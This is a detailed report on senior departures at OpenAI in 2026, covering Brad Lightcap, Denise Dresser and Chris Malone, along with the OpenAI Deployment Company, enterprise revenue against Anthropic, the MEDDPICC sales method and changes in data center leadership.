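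The slowdown of Astra is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. According to The Next Web, the company slowed the model because it found that its cyber capabilities had reached a threshold it classed as critical. Identifying such thresholds was a large part of the Preparedness team's job, and somebody at OpenAI was evidently still doing it after the July changes.

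### How these exits differ from the commercial ones

Lightcap and Dresser were responsible for revenue, and Malone for the data centers. Heidecke and Agarwal dealt with the risks of the models, while Bakalar and Achiam worked on AI's broader effects on people. The commercial side reported to Altman and Brockman, and the safety teams to Chen. Simo's resignation changed who ran sales and products but had no direct effect on who ran safety, though the two reorganizations fell in the same week.

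The reasons for the departures may also differ. An unnamed source told Axios that the company's recent departures were seen as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but did not say which of them this covered. The description might apply to somebody with a sales target, though it is hard to see what underperformance would mean for an ethicist or a futurist.

Safety staff can also leave because they disagree with how their employer treats risk. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, did so in May 2024 and said publicly that OpenAI had put appealing products ahead of safety. His case can't explain the 2026 exits, because none of the four is on record with a similar complaint. More ordinary explanations are just as plausible. Achiam had lost his team, and Heidecke was getting a new boss. AI companies also recruit safety specialists from one another, as OpenAI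 did with Scandinaro.

OpenAI hired Rajic from outside the company as its new head of sales and announced the appointment along with Dresser's exit. But it filled the safety vacancies by promoting Glaese and Jain from within, and it named nobody to take over Bakalar's work.

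## Brad Lightcap announces his exit on August 11

On Tuesday, August 11, a day after the news about Bakalar, Brad Lightcap told OpenAI's staff and then the public that he was leaving. Forlini called his departure the most significant of the year because he had been there for eight years and had created much of the company's structure. The practical loss was smaller than that suggests, because other people already ran the main teams Lightcap had started: Friar had finance, Kwon had government work, Dresser still had sales and Brockman oversaw daily operations. OpenAI mostly lost his experience, including his knowledge of deals and partnerships he had worked on for years.

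### From Y Combinator to chief operating officer

Lightcap studied economics and history at Duke University and led finance and operations projects at Dropbox, according to the Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap*, a speaker biography he supplied. He then joined Y Combinator Continuity, a fund the startup accelerator set up to invest in more mature companies. Altman was running Y Combinator at the time.

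In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with 40 employees, no product and no clear source of revenue. Altman needed somebody to manage its money and asked Lightcap to help him find candidates. Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, but none of them wanted the job, so he took it himself as a stopgap. 王 (2026), in *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业*, retells this story from CNBC and calls Lightcap the company's first business employee.

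In his farewell message, Lightcap recalled that Altman had introduced him to Brockman and Sutskever, who argued that AGI could become achievable as models scaled predictably, according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*. Fortune noted in 2025 that he had also described the OpenAI he joined as a "sleepy nonprofit".

Lightcap was chief financial officer until 2022, then COO. He also managed the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. He said he built the "first versions" of the finance, legal, human resources, corporate security, government, go-to-market and partnerships teams.

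The go-to-market team grew especially fast. Lightcap told CNBC that customers came from every direction in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot. By mid-2025 he had expanded the team from about 50 people to more than 700, including staff for sales, customer success, developer relations and strategic partnerships. *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* (2025), an admiring blog post, gives the same numbers and says the growth took 18 months. It puts OpenAI's workforce at 3,000 in November 2025, so roughly a quarter of the company worked on selling its products and looking after customers.

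The blog post also credits Lightcap with the business model that brought in $12 billion in annual recurring revenue by July 2025. That may be too much credit for one executive, since even in March 2026 OpenAI earned more from consumers than from its enterprise business, and most ChatGPT subscribers never speak to a salesperson.

Lightcap's part in the crisis of November 2023 is harder to judge. *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* claims that OpenAI kept operating largely because of his crisis management, but the public record doesn't support a claim that strong. His best-documented act that week was a memo to staff the day after the board fired Altman. He wrote that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's finances, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. This was useful because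 OpenAI needed to keep its customers, and outsiders could have read the board's complaint about Altman's candor as a hint of fraud.

When Altman put Lightcap in charge of OpenAI's daily operations in March 2025, Fortune asked whether Lightcap could be the company's next chief executive. The blog post still described him in November as the man who really ran the business, although Simo had taken charge of the business and operational teams in August.

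On December 9, the day OpenAI announced that it had hired Dresser, Lightcap explained at a Fortune conference in San Francisco how the company would sell more to businesses. Altman had declared a "code red" the week before, telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other plans, including advertising. *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lightcap called this "quite refreshing" for a company that was "doing a bazillion things".

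He also pointed out a gap in what OpenAI offered companies. It had finished products such as ChatGPT for their employees and programming interfaces for developers building their own applications, but few tools that employees could direct and that also reached deep into their employer's systems. His main project the following spring dealt with a similar problem, though it relied more on engineers than on a new product.

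### Special projects and the OpenAI Deployment Company

In the April memo, Simo described Lightcap's special projects as complex deals and investments. The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* also links him to the integration of io, designer Jony Ive's hardware startup, but he welcomed that team in 2025, while he was still COO. The largest project anyone has tied to his new role is the joint venture with private equity firms, which became the OpenAI Deployment Company.

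OpenAI launched the venture on May 11, 2026, five weeks after Lightcap changed jobs. *"상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각* (설, 2026), a Korean report on his exit, says he led the launch, but OpenAI's own announcement does not mention him. The April memo had put him in charge of the venture, so he probably did much of the work of bringing the investors together, though it is unclear how much of the deal was already in place by then.

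The company exists to help the many businesses that pay for AI models and then struggle to use them for anything important. It sends forward deployed engineers to work inside a client's organization and build software around the way the client operates. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) notes that the data analysis company Palantir has long worked this way. Anthropic was building a similar services company for mid-sized businesses.

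According to OpenAI (2026), the engineers typically start by examining where AI could create the most value for the client. They then choose a few work processes to start with, together with the client's managers and staff. Next they design, build and test the systems on site, and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and internal controls so that employees can rely on them in daily work. At OpenAI's older in-house program, a team usually had one to five engineers and stayed for several months to several years, according to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from the end of July.

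The Spanish bank BBVA gave the newspaper an example from that program. Its staff had spent months on an application for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, which included using AI agents to check the output of other agents. The tool's accuracy rose from less than 60 percent to 80 percent, though a 20 percent error rate is still high for a bank deciding whom to lend to. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in reporting success.

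Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that install and connect business software) joined OpenAI in the venture. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp. and Warburg Pincus are among the other founding partners. Together, the investment firms and consultancies sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which are obvious first customers.

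The consultancies are in a more awkward position, because the Deployment Company does work that businesses used to buy from firms like them. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (a separate firm from Bain Capital) all invested anyway. They may have decided that a share in a competitor was better than none. 赵 reports that OpenAI was also putting $150 million into a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, to help sell and install its products.

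The Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion to expand and buy other firms. C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches “OpenAI Deployment Company”* values it at about $10 billion and puts Brookfield's contribution at $500 million. An investment of $4 billion would buy about 29 percent of the company if the $10 billion excludes the new cash, as Axios had reported in April, or 40 percent if it includes the cash. Either share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority of the company and controls it.

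Some of the money paid for engineers. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with clients including the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. Tomoro was to bring about 150 specialists, according to Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised OpenAI on both deals. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, for an undisclosed price. That deal was to bring the number of engineers at the Deployment Company into the hundreds. OpenAI also lent the company some of its own engineers.

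The venture had barely begun working for clients when Lightcap announced his exit. At the end of July it was still choosing its first customers, giving priority to companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. Lightcap had helped bring in the investors and the money, but it was too early to tell whether the idea worked.

OpenAI also did not name anyone to take over Lightcap's oversight of the Deployment Company when he left. Brockman may have inherited that task, since he was in charge of the enterprise business by August. The venture's best-known manager is Arnaud Fournier, its chief technology officer, who had spent four years leading a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers at OpenAI. He spoke for the venture that summer, telling the Journal that the gap between what models could do and what people did with them had never been so wide. His public role does not show that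 he succeeded Lightcap, who had overseen the venture from OpenAI's side.

### The farewell message

Lightcap posted his message on X and sent a similar memo to staff the same day. He wrote that he was leaving "to start something new" and called the news bittersweet. He did not say what the new thing was, or whether it was a company. 王 took the phrase as a hint that he would found one, which is the natural reading. Forlini thought it would be "a major shock" if he joined a competing AI laboratory.

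He was almost as vague about the subject. He wrote that over the last few months he had been thinking about "the next horizon" and "what would stand in the way of mission success", which seems to mean obstacles that could keep AGI from arriving or from benefiting everyone. He believed there were "a few important new things the world will need to get right". Forlini suggested politics, infrastructure or public acceptance of AI. The phrase "the world" suggests problems outside OpenAI's own research, but it could describe the work of an energy company or a policy institute.

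Lightcap promised to stay for a few more weeks to help with the handover. OpenAI let him announce the news himself and keep working, which suggests an orderly exit, because a company that has fallen out with an executive often cuts off their access at once.

He also wrote that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", that he was "not going far" and that he would help with the mission "from a different vantage point". Such warmth is weak evidence of his opinion of OpenAI, because executives rarely criticize a company they are leaving on good terms, especially one that is about to go public and in which they probably own shares. OpenAI had closed a tender offer the day before, so he may also have had a chance to sell some shares. "Not going far" is more informative, because it leaves room for his new venture to work with OpenAI as a partner, supplier or customer.

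Lightcap's decision is harder to reconcile with his statement that "Sitting here today, mission success feels within sight". The Next Web found it odd that somebody who believed this would leave shortly before a listing. Lightcap would presumably answer that the remaining obstacles lie elsewhere and that he can do more about them from outside. He closed with an old joke among OpenAI employees, that the real AGI is the friends you made along the way.

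Altman replied under the post on the day of the announcement, as 王 had printed the reply before midnight in New York. He thanked Lightcap, wrote that OpenAI could not have come this far without him, and said he looked forward to working together on what came next. Forlini's article appeared too early to include the reply. The Next Web also missed it and called Altman's silence unusual for a chief executive who tends to post warmly about people who leave. Altman's mention of future work fits Lightcap's "not going far", and the two men may already have discussed how they would cooperate.

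### Was Lightcap sidelined in April?

Headlines that described Lightcap as OpenAI's COO in August were four months out of date. In April, as he gave up the role, Business Chief wrongly wrote in a photo caption that he "will assume the role of COO". The August error matters because a company that loses its COO shortly before an IPO has an urgent vacancy to fill, whereas OpenAI had already distributed the COO's work in April and left the post empty.

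Lightcap had been losing responsibilities for almost a year when he announced his exit, first to Simo and then to Dresser. He had led a go-to-market team of more than 700 people, but the venture he oversaw after his role changed in April started with about 150 specialists from a firm that OpenAI had only just agreed to buy.

Lightcap gained a direct line to Altman, confirmed in the memo that Bloomberg saw, and a project that was important to the company. OpenAI needed enterprise sales to grow before its listing, and the venture was a serious attempt to achieve that, with $4 billion and access to thousands of potential customers. It therefore seems unlikely that Altman was trying to sideline him. Dealmaking also suited Lightcap, who had come to OpenAI from an investment fund.

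Lightcap has not complained in public about the change. He said in his message that he had spent "the last few months" thinking about the next horizon, which is roughly the period since April. The message is consistent with two explanations. He may have lost interest in OpenAI's daily business and asked for a different role, or he may have started to look elsewhere because the company had taken that business away from him.

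OpenAI told Reuters that Lightcap's responsibilities had already moved away from the daily management of its larger organizations, and that it did not expect his departure to affect its teams, according to Channel Insider's *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years*. The statement was meant to reassure customers and investors, but it also confirms that by August he no longer ran much of the company. Channel Insider, which writes for firms that resell and install technology, was less sure that nothing would change. It expected those firms to watch whether OpenAI altered its partner programs or joint selling, which had been part of Lightcap's work as COO.

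None of the reports quotes anyone, named or unnamed, who says Lightcap left because of what happened in April. The unnamed source who told Axios about an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders did not name him, and Axios attributed the summer's changes mainly to strategy.

The April change was a demotion for Lightcap in rank and authority, whatever OpenAI called it. But "sidelined" is too strong, because the Deployment Company mattered and he reported to Altman. It is still unknown whether he was pushed out of the COO role or chose to leave it, and knowing which would help explain his August exit more than anything in his farewell message.

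## Denise Dresser is replaced on August 13

On Thursday, August 13, two days after Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI named Dali Rajic chief revenue officer, replacing Denise Dresser, who would leave after a short handover. Her exit is harder to explain than Lightcap's, because she had gained duties in April while he lost them, and the business she ran was growing faster than OpenAI had planned.

### Why OpenAI hired the head of Slack

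Dresser was OpenAI's first chief revenue officer. Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025) connected her appointment in its headline with the company's "multibillion-dollar losses". ChatGPT had spread among consumers with little help from salespeople, but large companies want security reviews, negotiated contracts and somebody to call when the product fails.

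Dresser had sold to such companies at Salesforce. She became head of Slack in 2023 and led its integration into Salesforce, which had agreed to buy it in 2020 for more than $27 billion, according to Business Chief's *Why Has OpenAI Hired Slack's CEO as Chief Revenue Officer?* She therefore knew how to run a large sales force and how to get office workers to adopt a new tool. Simo, who announced the hire with her, wanted to put AI tools "into the hands of millions of workers" and said Dresser had led that kind of shift before. OpenAI wrote that its customers were moving on from pilot projects and wanted AI they could depend on across their organizations, and Dresser's job was to turn those pilots into large, lasting contracts.

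Dresser was to report to Lightcap, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack CEO as its chief revenue officer*. By April she reported to Simo, who was on leave, and from early July she reported to Brockman, her third boss in about seven months. When she joined, she wrote on LinkedIn that she looked forward to working with Altman, Simo, Lightcap and Friar. By the time OpenAI announced her exit, Simo had resigned and Lightcap was leaving.

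Dresser (2026) set out her strategy on April 8 in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, after meeting hundreds of customers. Companies had repeatedly told her that they were tired of separate AI tools that did not work together. She wanted to sell them Frontier, a platform for building and managing all their AI agents, and the planned super app, which employees would use to give those agents work. Frontier lets a company connect its agents to its own data and control what each agent may do. Oracle, State Farm and Uber were already using it.

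Dresser's own department used an agent to research companies that asked about OpenAI's products, score them, email the promising ones and update the customer database.

### Her record in figures

Friar said in January 2026 that enterprise customers made up 40 percent of OpenAI's business and could reach 50 percent by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*. In April, Dresser put the share at more than 40 percent and kept the same target. When her exit became public in August, Axios reported that OpenAI still expected to reach 50 percent by the end of the year.

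On August 14, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue. "We entered the year at 60-40", she said, adding that the enterprise side had grown much faster than expected. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* cites an unnamed person at the meeting as its source for these remarks.

Her claim is consistent with the growth figures for July. Total revenue rose 20 percent from the month before, and annualized revenue from business customers rose 32 percent. At those rates, the enterprise share grows by a tenth in a single month, for example from 45.5 to 50 percent. (The Next Web writes that "business customers" rose 32 percent, which sounds like a count of companies. Axios, citing the New York Times newsletter DealBook, makes clear that the figure is for revenue.)

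The change was larger in dollars. In March, OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, a little over $800 million of it from businesses. Half of a $40 billion run rate is about $1.7 billion a month, so enterprise revenue had roughly doubled in less than five months.

By OpenAI's count, the number of business customers also doubled, from more than one million when Dresser arrived to more than two million when she left. That count is a poor guide to revenue because it gives a small accounting firm the same weight as Walmart. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses payment data from the expense management company's customers, shows that in July the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $7,400. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote a month later that this top group accounts for the vast majority of AI developers' enterprise revenue.

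It is unclear how much of the growth was due to Dresser. Large enterprises, the customers a sales team works on longest, accounted for most of July's increase. But OpenAI also released new models that month, and Codex had grown more than fivefold between January and early April, so the products themselves may explain some of the growth. The figures do rule out the simplest explanation for replacing her, that enterprise sales had fallen short of OpenAI's plan.

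### OpenAI against Anthropic

Anthropic was growing even faster over the year as a whole. Its revenue from April to June was more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter, and its run rate passed $65 billion at the end of July. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) takes these preliminary figures from documents Bloomberg saw. Fortune (2026) warned that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

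Dresser had made the same point more forcefully. *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026) reports that she wrote in an internal memo in April that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high. She objected to how Anthropic counted sales through Amazon and Google, which offer its models to their cloud customers and share the revenue. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can count either $100 or $80 as revenue. Dresser argued that Anthropic was counting the larger amount. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* agrees that such figures are opaque, but disputes her claim that OpenAI's figures were close to the standard for a public company.

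Anthropic remains ahead even after a generous allowance for her objection. Nusca put each company's reported revenue at around $2 billion a month in April, or $24 billion a year, so Dresser was disputing about a third of Anthropic's total. Taking a third off $65 billion leaves about $43 billion, still more than OpenAI's $40 billion. The gap in enterprise sales is wider. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January that businesses provided 80 percent of its revenue. If that share still held in July, Anthropic's annualized sales to businesses were about $35 billion after the reduction, compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI.

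The accounting dispute does not affect Ramp's data, which show what customers paid rather than what the developers reported. The sample covers 70,000 companies (Willison, 2026). Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, when 34.4 percent of these businesses paid for its products and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's lead grew from 2.1 percentage points in April to 3.8 in July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at 4 points in August. However, the index covers only Ramp's American customers, and it measures how many businesses pay, not how much they spend.

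| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise share of business, January 2026 | 40% | 80% | Statements by Friar and Amodei about their own companies |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | More than $11.5 billion | Press reports of company figures |
| Run rate, July to August 2026 | $40 billion | More than $65 billion | Friar's remarks to shareholders; documents seen by Bloomberg |
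| Businesses paying for its products, July 2026 | 39.7% | 43.5% | Payment data from Ramp |

Only the last row comes from outsiders. Reporters obtained the revenue figures independently, but the companies had produced them.

Axios credited Dresser with helping OpenAI catch up with the competition. Ramp's figures on the number of customers don't support that, but OpenAI did better with its most expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, businesses spent about a third more on it than on Anthropic's Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token (the unit of text that developers charge for).

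Customers were also watching their bills more closely. Friar told shareholders that customers had stopped "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff use as much AI as they liked, and now compared what they got for their money. OpenAI responded by cutting prices, so its sales team had to sell more to bring in the same revenue.

### Two accounts of the exit

Dresser told colleagues she was leaving in a message that she also posted on LinkedIn, according to Channel Insider's *Pre-IPO Pressure Mounts as OpenAI Sees Second Senior Exit in Single Week*. She wrote that she had made "the difficult decision to leave OpenAI in the coming weeks" for other opportunities. Outlook Business also quotes her as saying that she was proud of what the team had accomplished and would be "cheering this remarkable team on". She did not name a new job or explain the decision further.

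OpenAI (2026) announced the change with a headline about Rajic's appointment. It mentioned Dresser in the third paragraph, thanking her for building the team and strengthening relationships with major customers. It wrote that she would leave "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period. Dresser had used the same phrase, which suggests that they had agreed on the wording. OpenAI did not say who decided that she would leave.

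Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission*, wrote that sources of her colleague Emily Forlini suggested OpenAI had decided to let Dresser go and take the post in a different direction. This brief claim is second-hand, and the sources are unnamed. Forlini's own profile of Rajic, published two days earlier, says only that Dresser's short tenure left many people wondering what had happened. Dresser did not respond to Forlini's request for comment.

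The timing gives it some support. OpenAI had a successor ready on the day it announced Dresser's exit, and he started within two weeks. Hiring the president of a large company normally takes longer, so OpenAI had probably been talking to Rajic before August 13. Those talks could have begun because Dresser had privately given notice, or because Brockman wanted someone else. According to Axios, Brockman was building his own team of leaders.

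Until shortly before her replacement, OpenAI presented Dresser as the public face of its enterprise business. She was the main presenter at a recent event on AI in companies, where she interviewed Altman on stage, and she often spoke to reporters. A company would be unlikely to give that role to someone it already planned to replace, so any decision to replace her probably came late. Her sales figures also don't fit well with an unnamed source's remark about underperforming leaders.

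Dresser probably left at least partly because OpenAI wanted a different head of sales. Her statement could still be accurate, since she could have decided to resign after learning that her boss wanted a change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* noted that neither side had given a reason.

Reports also disagree about how long she stayed. The Next Web gives eight months, The Stack gives "less than nine months", and The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* gives nine months. OpenAI announced her hire on December 9, eight months and four days before it named her successor on August 13. She may have started work later, because she wrote on April 8 that she had just finished her first 90 days, which suggests a start around January 8. In that case, she had worked there for a little over seven months by August 13. Eight months is the best short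 answer, and nine is right only if she stayed into September for the handover.

### Dali Rajic

Rajic was 53 and had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google bought for $32 billion in a deal that closed in March 2026. He was born in what is now Croatia, grew up in Germany and moved to the United States at 16.

Rajic has sold technical products to large companies since 2012. That year he joined AppDynamics, whose software monitors how well a company's applications run, and he later became its chief revenue officer. He helped present the company to investors before its planned IPO in January 2017, but Cisco agreed to buy it for $3.7 billion the day before it was due to list. He moved to the cloud security company Zscaler in 2019 and to Wiz in 2024. From this experience he knew how to prepare a sales organization for investors' questions, which was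 useful to OpenAI.

His security background was also useful. OpenAI wanted to sell companies more AI for preventing break-ins, and had expanded Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, three days before announcing his appointment.

Josh Kushner, the founder of the investment firm Thrive and an investor in OpenAI, introduced Rajic to the company, according to CNBC. The Next Web attributes this to a person familiar with the recruiting. Brockman then chose Rajic, according to Forlini's source. As an investor, Kushner has an obvious interest in who leads sales shortly before an IPO, but he also has good reason to recommend somebody capable.

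Jyoti Bansal, who had hired Rajic at AppDynamics, told Forlini that Rajic was "definitely the guy" if OpenAI was behind in enterprise sales. A source with ties to Anthropic called the hire a "coup". Other former colleagues described Rajic as disciplined, blunt and extremely intense.

### How MEDDPICC works

Rajic treats selling as mostly a science, former colleagues told Forlini. He follows MEDDPICC, a method whose letters stand for eight things a salesperson has to find out about a possible deal. It goes back to 1996 and the Boston software company PTC. One of its creators, John McMahon, later worked with Rajic at BMC Software and became his mentor.

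Take an invented example, in which OpenAI wants to sell an insurer an AI agent that helps process car insurance claims.

1. Metrics are the customer's expected gains in numbers. The insurer handles 400,000 claims a year, and the agent would save 15 minutes on each, or 100,000 hours of work.
2. The economic buyer is the person who can approve the money. The head of claims likes the product, but only the chief financial officer can agree to spend $2 million a year.
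3. Decision criteria are the standards the product has to meet. The agent must match experienced staff on 1,000 old claims, and it must keep customers' data inside the insurer's systems.
4. The decision process covers who decides, in what order and by when. A trial ends on October 31, and a management committee votes in the middle of November.
5. The paper process is the legal and purchasing work between the decision and the signature. The insurer's lawyers need four weeks.
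6. Identify pain means finding the problem that makes the customer want to act now. After a big storm, policyholders wait three weeks for their money, and some of them switch to another insurer.
7. The champion is an influential employee who argues for the purchase when the salesperson is not in the room. The head of claims could do this, provided that the chief financial officer listens to her.
8. Competition includes rival products and the customer's option of doing nothing. The insurer is also testing Claude.

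From the answers, a sales manager can judge whether the deal is real and when the money might arrive. On this timetable the insurer would sign in mid-December, so the manager can include the deal in the fourth-quarter forecast. If the trial runs three weeks late, the insurer won't sign until January. If the salesperson has never spoken to the chief financial officer, a strict manager leaves the deal out of the forecast. Checking every large deal this way gives a company a sales forecast it can defend to investors, and one of Rajic's former colleagues told Forlini that they would want this kind of predictability before the IPO.

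MEDDPICC is better for predicting whether a customer will sign a contract than how much they will spend afterward. Many of OpenAI's business customers pay for what they use, so this is a problem when they are trying to get more from every dollar. The insurer in the example could sign in December and then send most of its claims to a cheaper model.

Rajic's approach also applies to the salespeople. Managers track early signs of success, such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations a new hire has arranged, and use them to judge within a few months who will do well. A former colleague said of the others, "you don't hesitate, you move them out of the business". That could be hard on a group of about 1,200 people who were already tired of constant change.

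A former employee who had worked under Dresser told Forlini that Dresser had also pushed for reliable, detailed reporting, but that she spent much of her time traveling to meet possible customers, "almost like the most senior salesperson" in the group. OpenAI's announcement emphasized Rajic's experience with "disciplined, metrics-led" sales organizations, so the company probably wanted more of that kind of reporting and less dependence on its sales leader's own meetings with customers.

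### RPT Partners and the exit of Kaylin Voss

In the same post, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help it build "a world-class go-to-market team". The Next Web describes RPT as a firm that recruits sales leaders. According to the firm's website, quoted by The Stack, it offers founders and boards advice on sales strategy, marketing and execution. OpenAI gave no details of the contract, but the stated aim of building a team suggests that recruiting was a large part of it.

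OpenAI brought in RPT on the day it replaced Dresser as head of sales, so it seems unlikely that the company only wanted to add people to her team. The Next Web concluded that a company happy with its sales organization would not hire somebody to rebuild it. That goes a little far, because a business that has doubled its customers in a year needs more managers even if it likes the ones it has.

One of her senior managers, Americas sales vice president Kaylin Voss, resigned about a week after the announcement, The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter. Voss had been at OpenAI for five months. She had previously been chief revenue officer of Slack and was returning to its parent company, Salesforce.

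About a month before Forlini's article of August 24, Voss was still explaining her plans to Forlini. She was dividing customers by industry, such as retail, telecommunications and manufacturing, and wanted to show them more clearly what they gained from using AI. Her reasons for leaving are not public. Plausible ones include loyalty to Dresser and the prospect of a new boss who would probably want to choose his own managers. Voss resigned before Rajic started, so he arrived with one of his most important sales posts to fill.

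## Chris Malone leaves as the data center plans change

By August 25, twelve days after OpenAI replaced Dresser, Anissa Gardizy had reported in The Wall Street Journal that Chris Malone, the head of data centers, had left. According to *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* (Faridi, 2026), her sources were anonymous, but an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the exit to Bloomberg the same day. Malone had left the week before, according to *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026).

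TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his departure or named his next employer, and that he did not answer a message from Bloomberg.

Reports say Malone spent 17 or 18 months at OpenAI. According to his LinkedIn profile, cited in IT之家's *在职约17个月* (2026), he joined as head of data centers in March 2025, so 17 months is closer.

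### Malone's career and his job

Malone is an engineer who has spent most of his career supplying computers with power and keeping them cool. He worked on thermal technology for servers at Hewlett-Packard from 1997 to 2007, according to The Org's online profile *Chris Malone*. He was a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank, at Google from 2008 to 2020, where he oversaw data center infrastructure and research on computer hardware. He held the same rank at Meta until he moved to OpenAI. He has a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT.

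A head of data centers first has to find sites. A large AI campus uses as much electricity as a big city, so the search depends on the power grid at least as much as on the price of land. The local utility has to check whether its lines can carry the load and often has to build new ones, which can take years. In Texas, where OpenAI has its flagship site, the main grid operator had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections in August, more than five times the state's record demand, according to *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Local resistance had also blocked or stalled at least 48 American data center projects, worth $156 billion.

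Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building's cooling system has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water but usually less electricity than closed systems, so the choice affects running costs and the chances of getting a permit. The Next Web reports that OpenAI advertised in August for someone to lead its power trading.

The building schedule matters because the chips are expensive. In 2025 Altman put the cost of 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. Much of that is for chips, which lose value when a better generation comes out. If a one-gigawatt campus opens six months late, billions of dollars' worth of equipment may sit unused.

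OpenAI also has to decide how much of this infrastructure to own. If it builds its own data center, it controls the design and timetable, but it has to raise the money and bears the loss if demand falls short. If it leases a whole facility, the landlord finances the building and the tenant usually supplies the chips. It can also rent servers from a cloud provider such as Oracle or Amazon, which supplies both the building and the chips. Renting servers requires the least money upfront but gives OpenAI the least control.

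### Who took over his work

In late 2025 Brockman ran OpenAI's infrastructure group. "The thing that's hard is execution", he told Fortune (2025) in November. Sachin Katti, previously chief technology and AI officer at Intel, joined OpenAI that month and later took over the group.

In March 2026 OpenAI divided its computing effort into three teams. One handled the technical design of data centers, another handled partnerships with cloud providers and chip companies, and the third managed facilities already in use, according to The Information, which cited two people familiar with the changes. The team leaders had previously reported to Brockman, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

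By August, three executives were doing Malone's former job. Uday Ruddarraju led the data center team. Brent Mayo, formerly of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, ran construction and delivery. Spas Lazarov, a former Apple director, led data center engineering. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity, but TechRadar and The Next Web wrote that the company had not named this person. It was probably Ruddarraju, who became "CTO of compute" in July, according to *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026).

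Malone had stopped reporting to Brockman and started reporting to Katti, a vice president. TechRadar dates this change to only weeks before his exit, but he may have switched in March, along with the team leaders.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had reorganized the group "earlier this year" to support the scale and pace of its work. It said it had "a strong, deeply experienced data center team in place, with clear leadership", Outlook Business reports. This was a fair response to concerns about an empty post, since Malone's successors were already working, but OpenAI did not explain why he had left. Brockman had played down the company's turnover in general the week before.

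The reorganization is the most likely reason Malone left. He had begun reporting to a lower-ranking boss than before, and other people had taken over most of his duties. But nobody quoted in the reports says that he resigned over it or that OpenAI dismissed him, and an engineer with his experience could easily have found another job in 2026.

The Next Web argued that losing Malone was riskier than losing a head of sales, because a data center program relies on personal relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders. His successors' early start reduces that risk. The loss of so many of his colleagues is a larger problem. In April, Gardizy reported in *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* that Peter Hoeschele, who had helped start OpenAI's main data center program, had left, and that Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan had told colleagues they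 were leaving. Infrastructure chief Keith Heyde also left in 2026. Including Malone, at least five senior infrastructure staff have left in eight months.

### Stargate and the move to leasing

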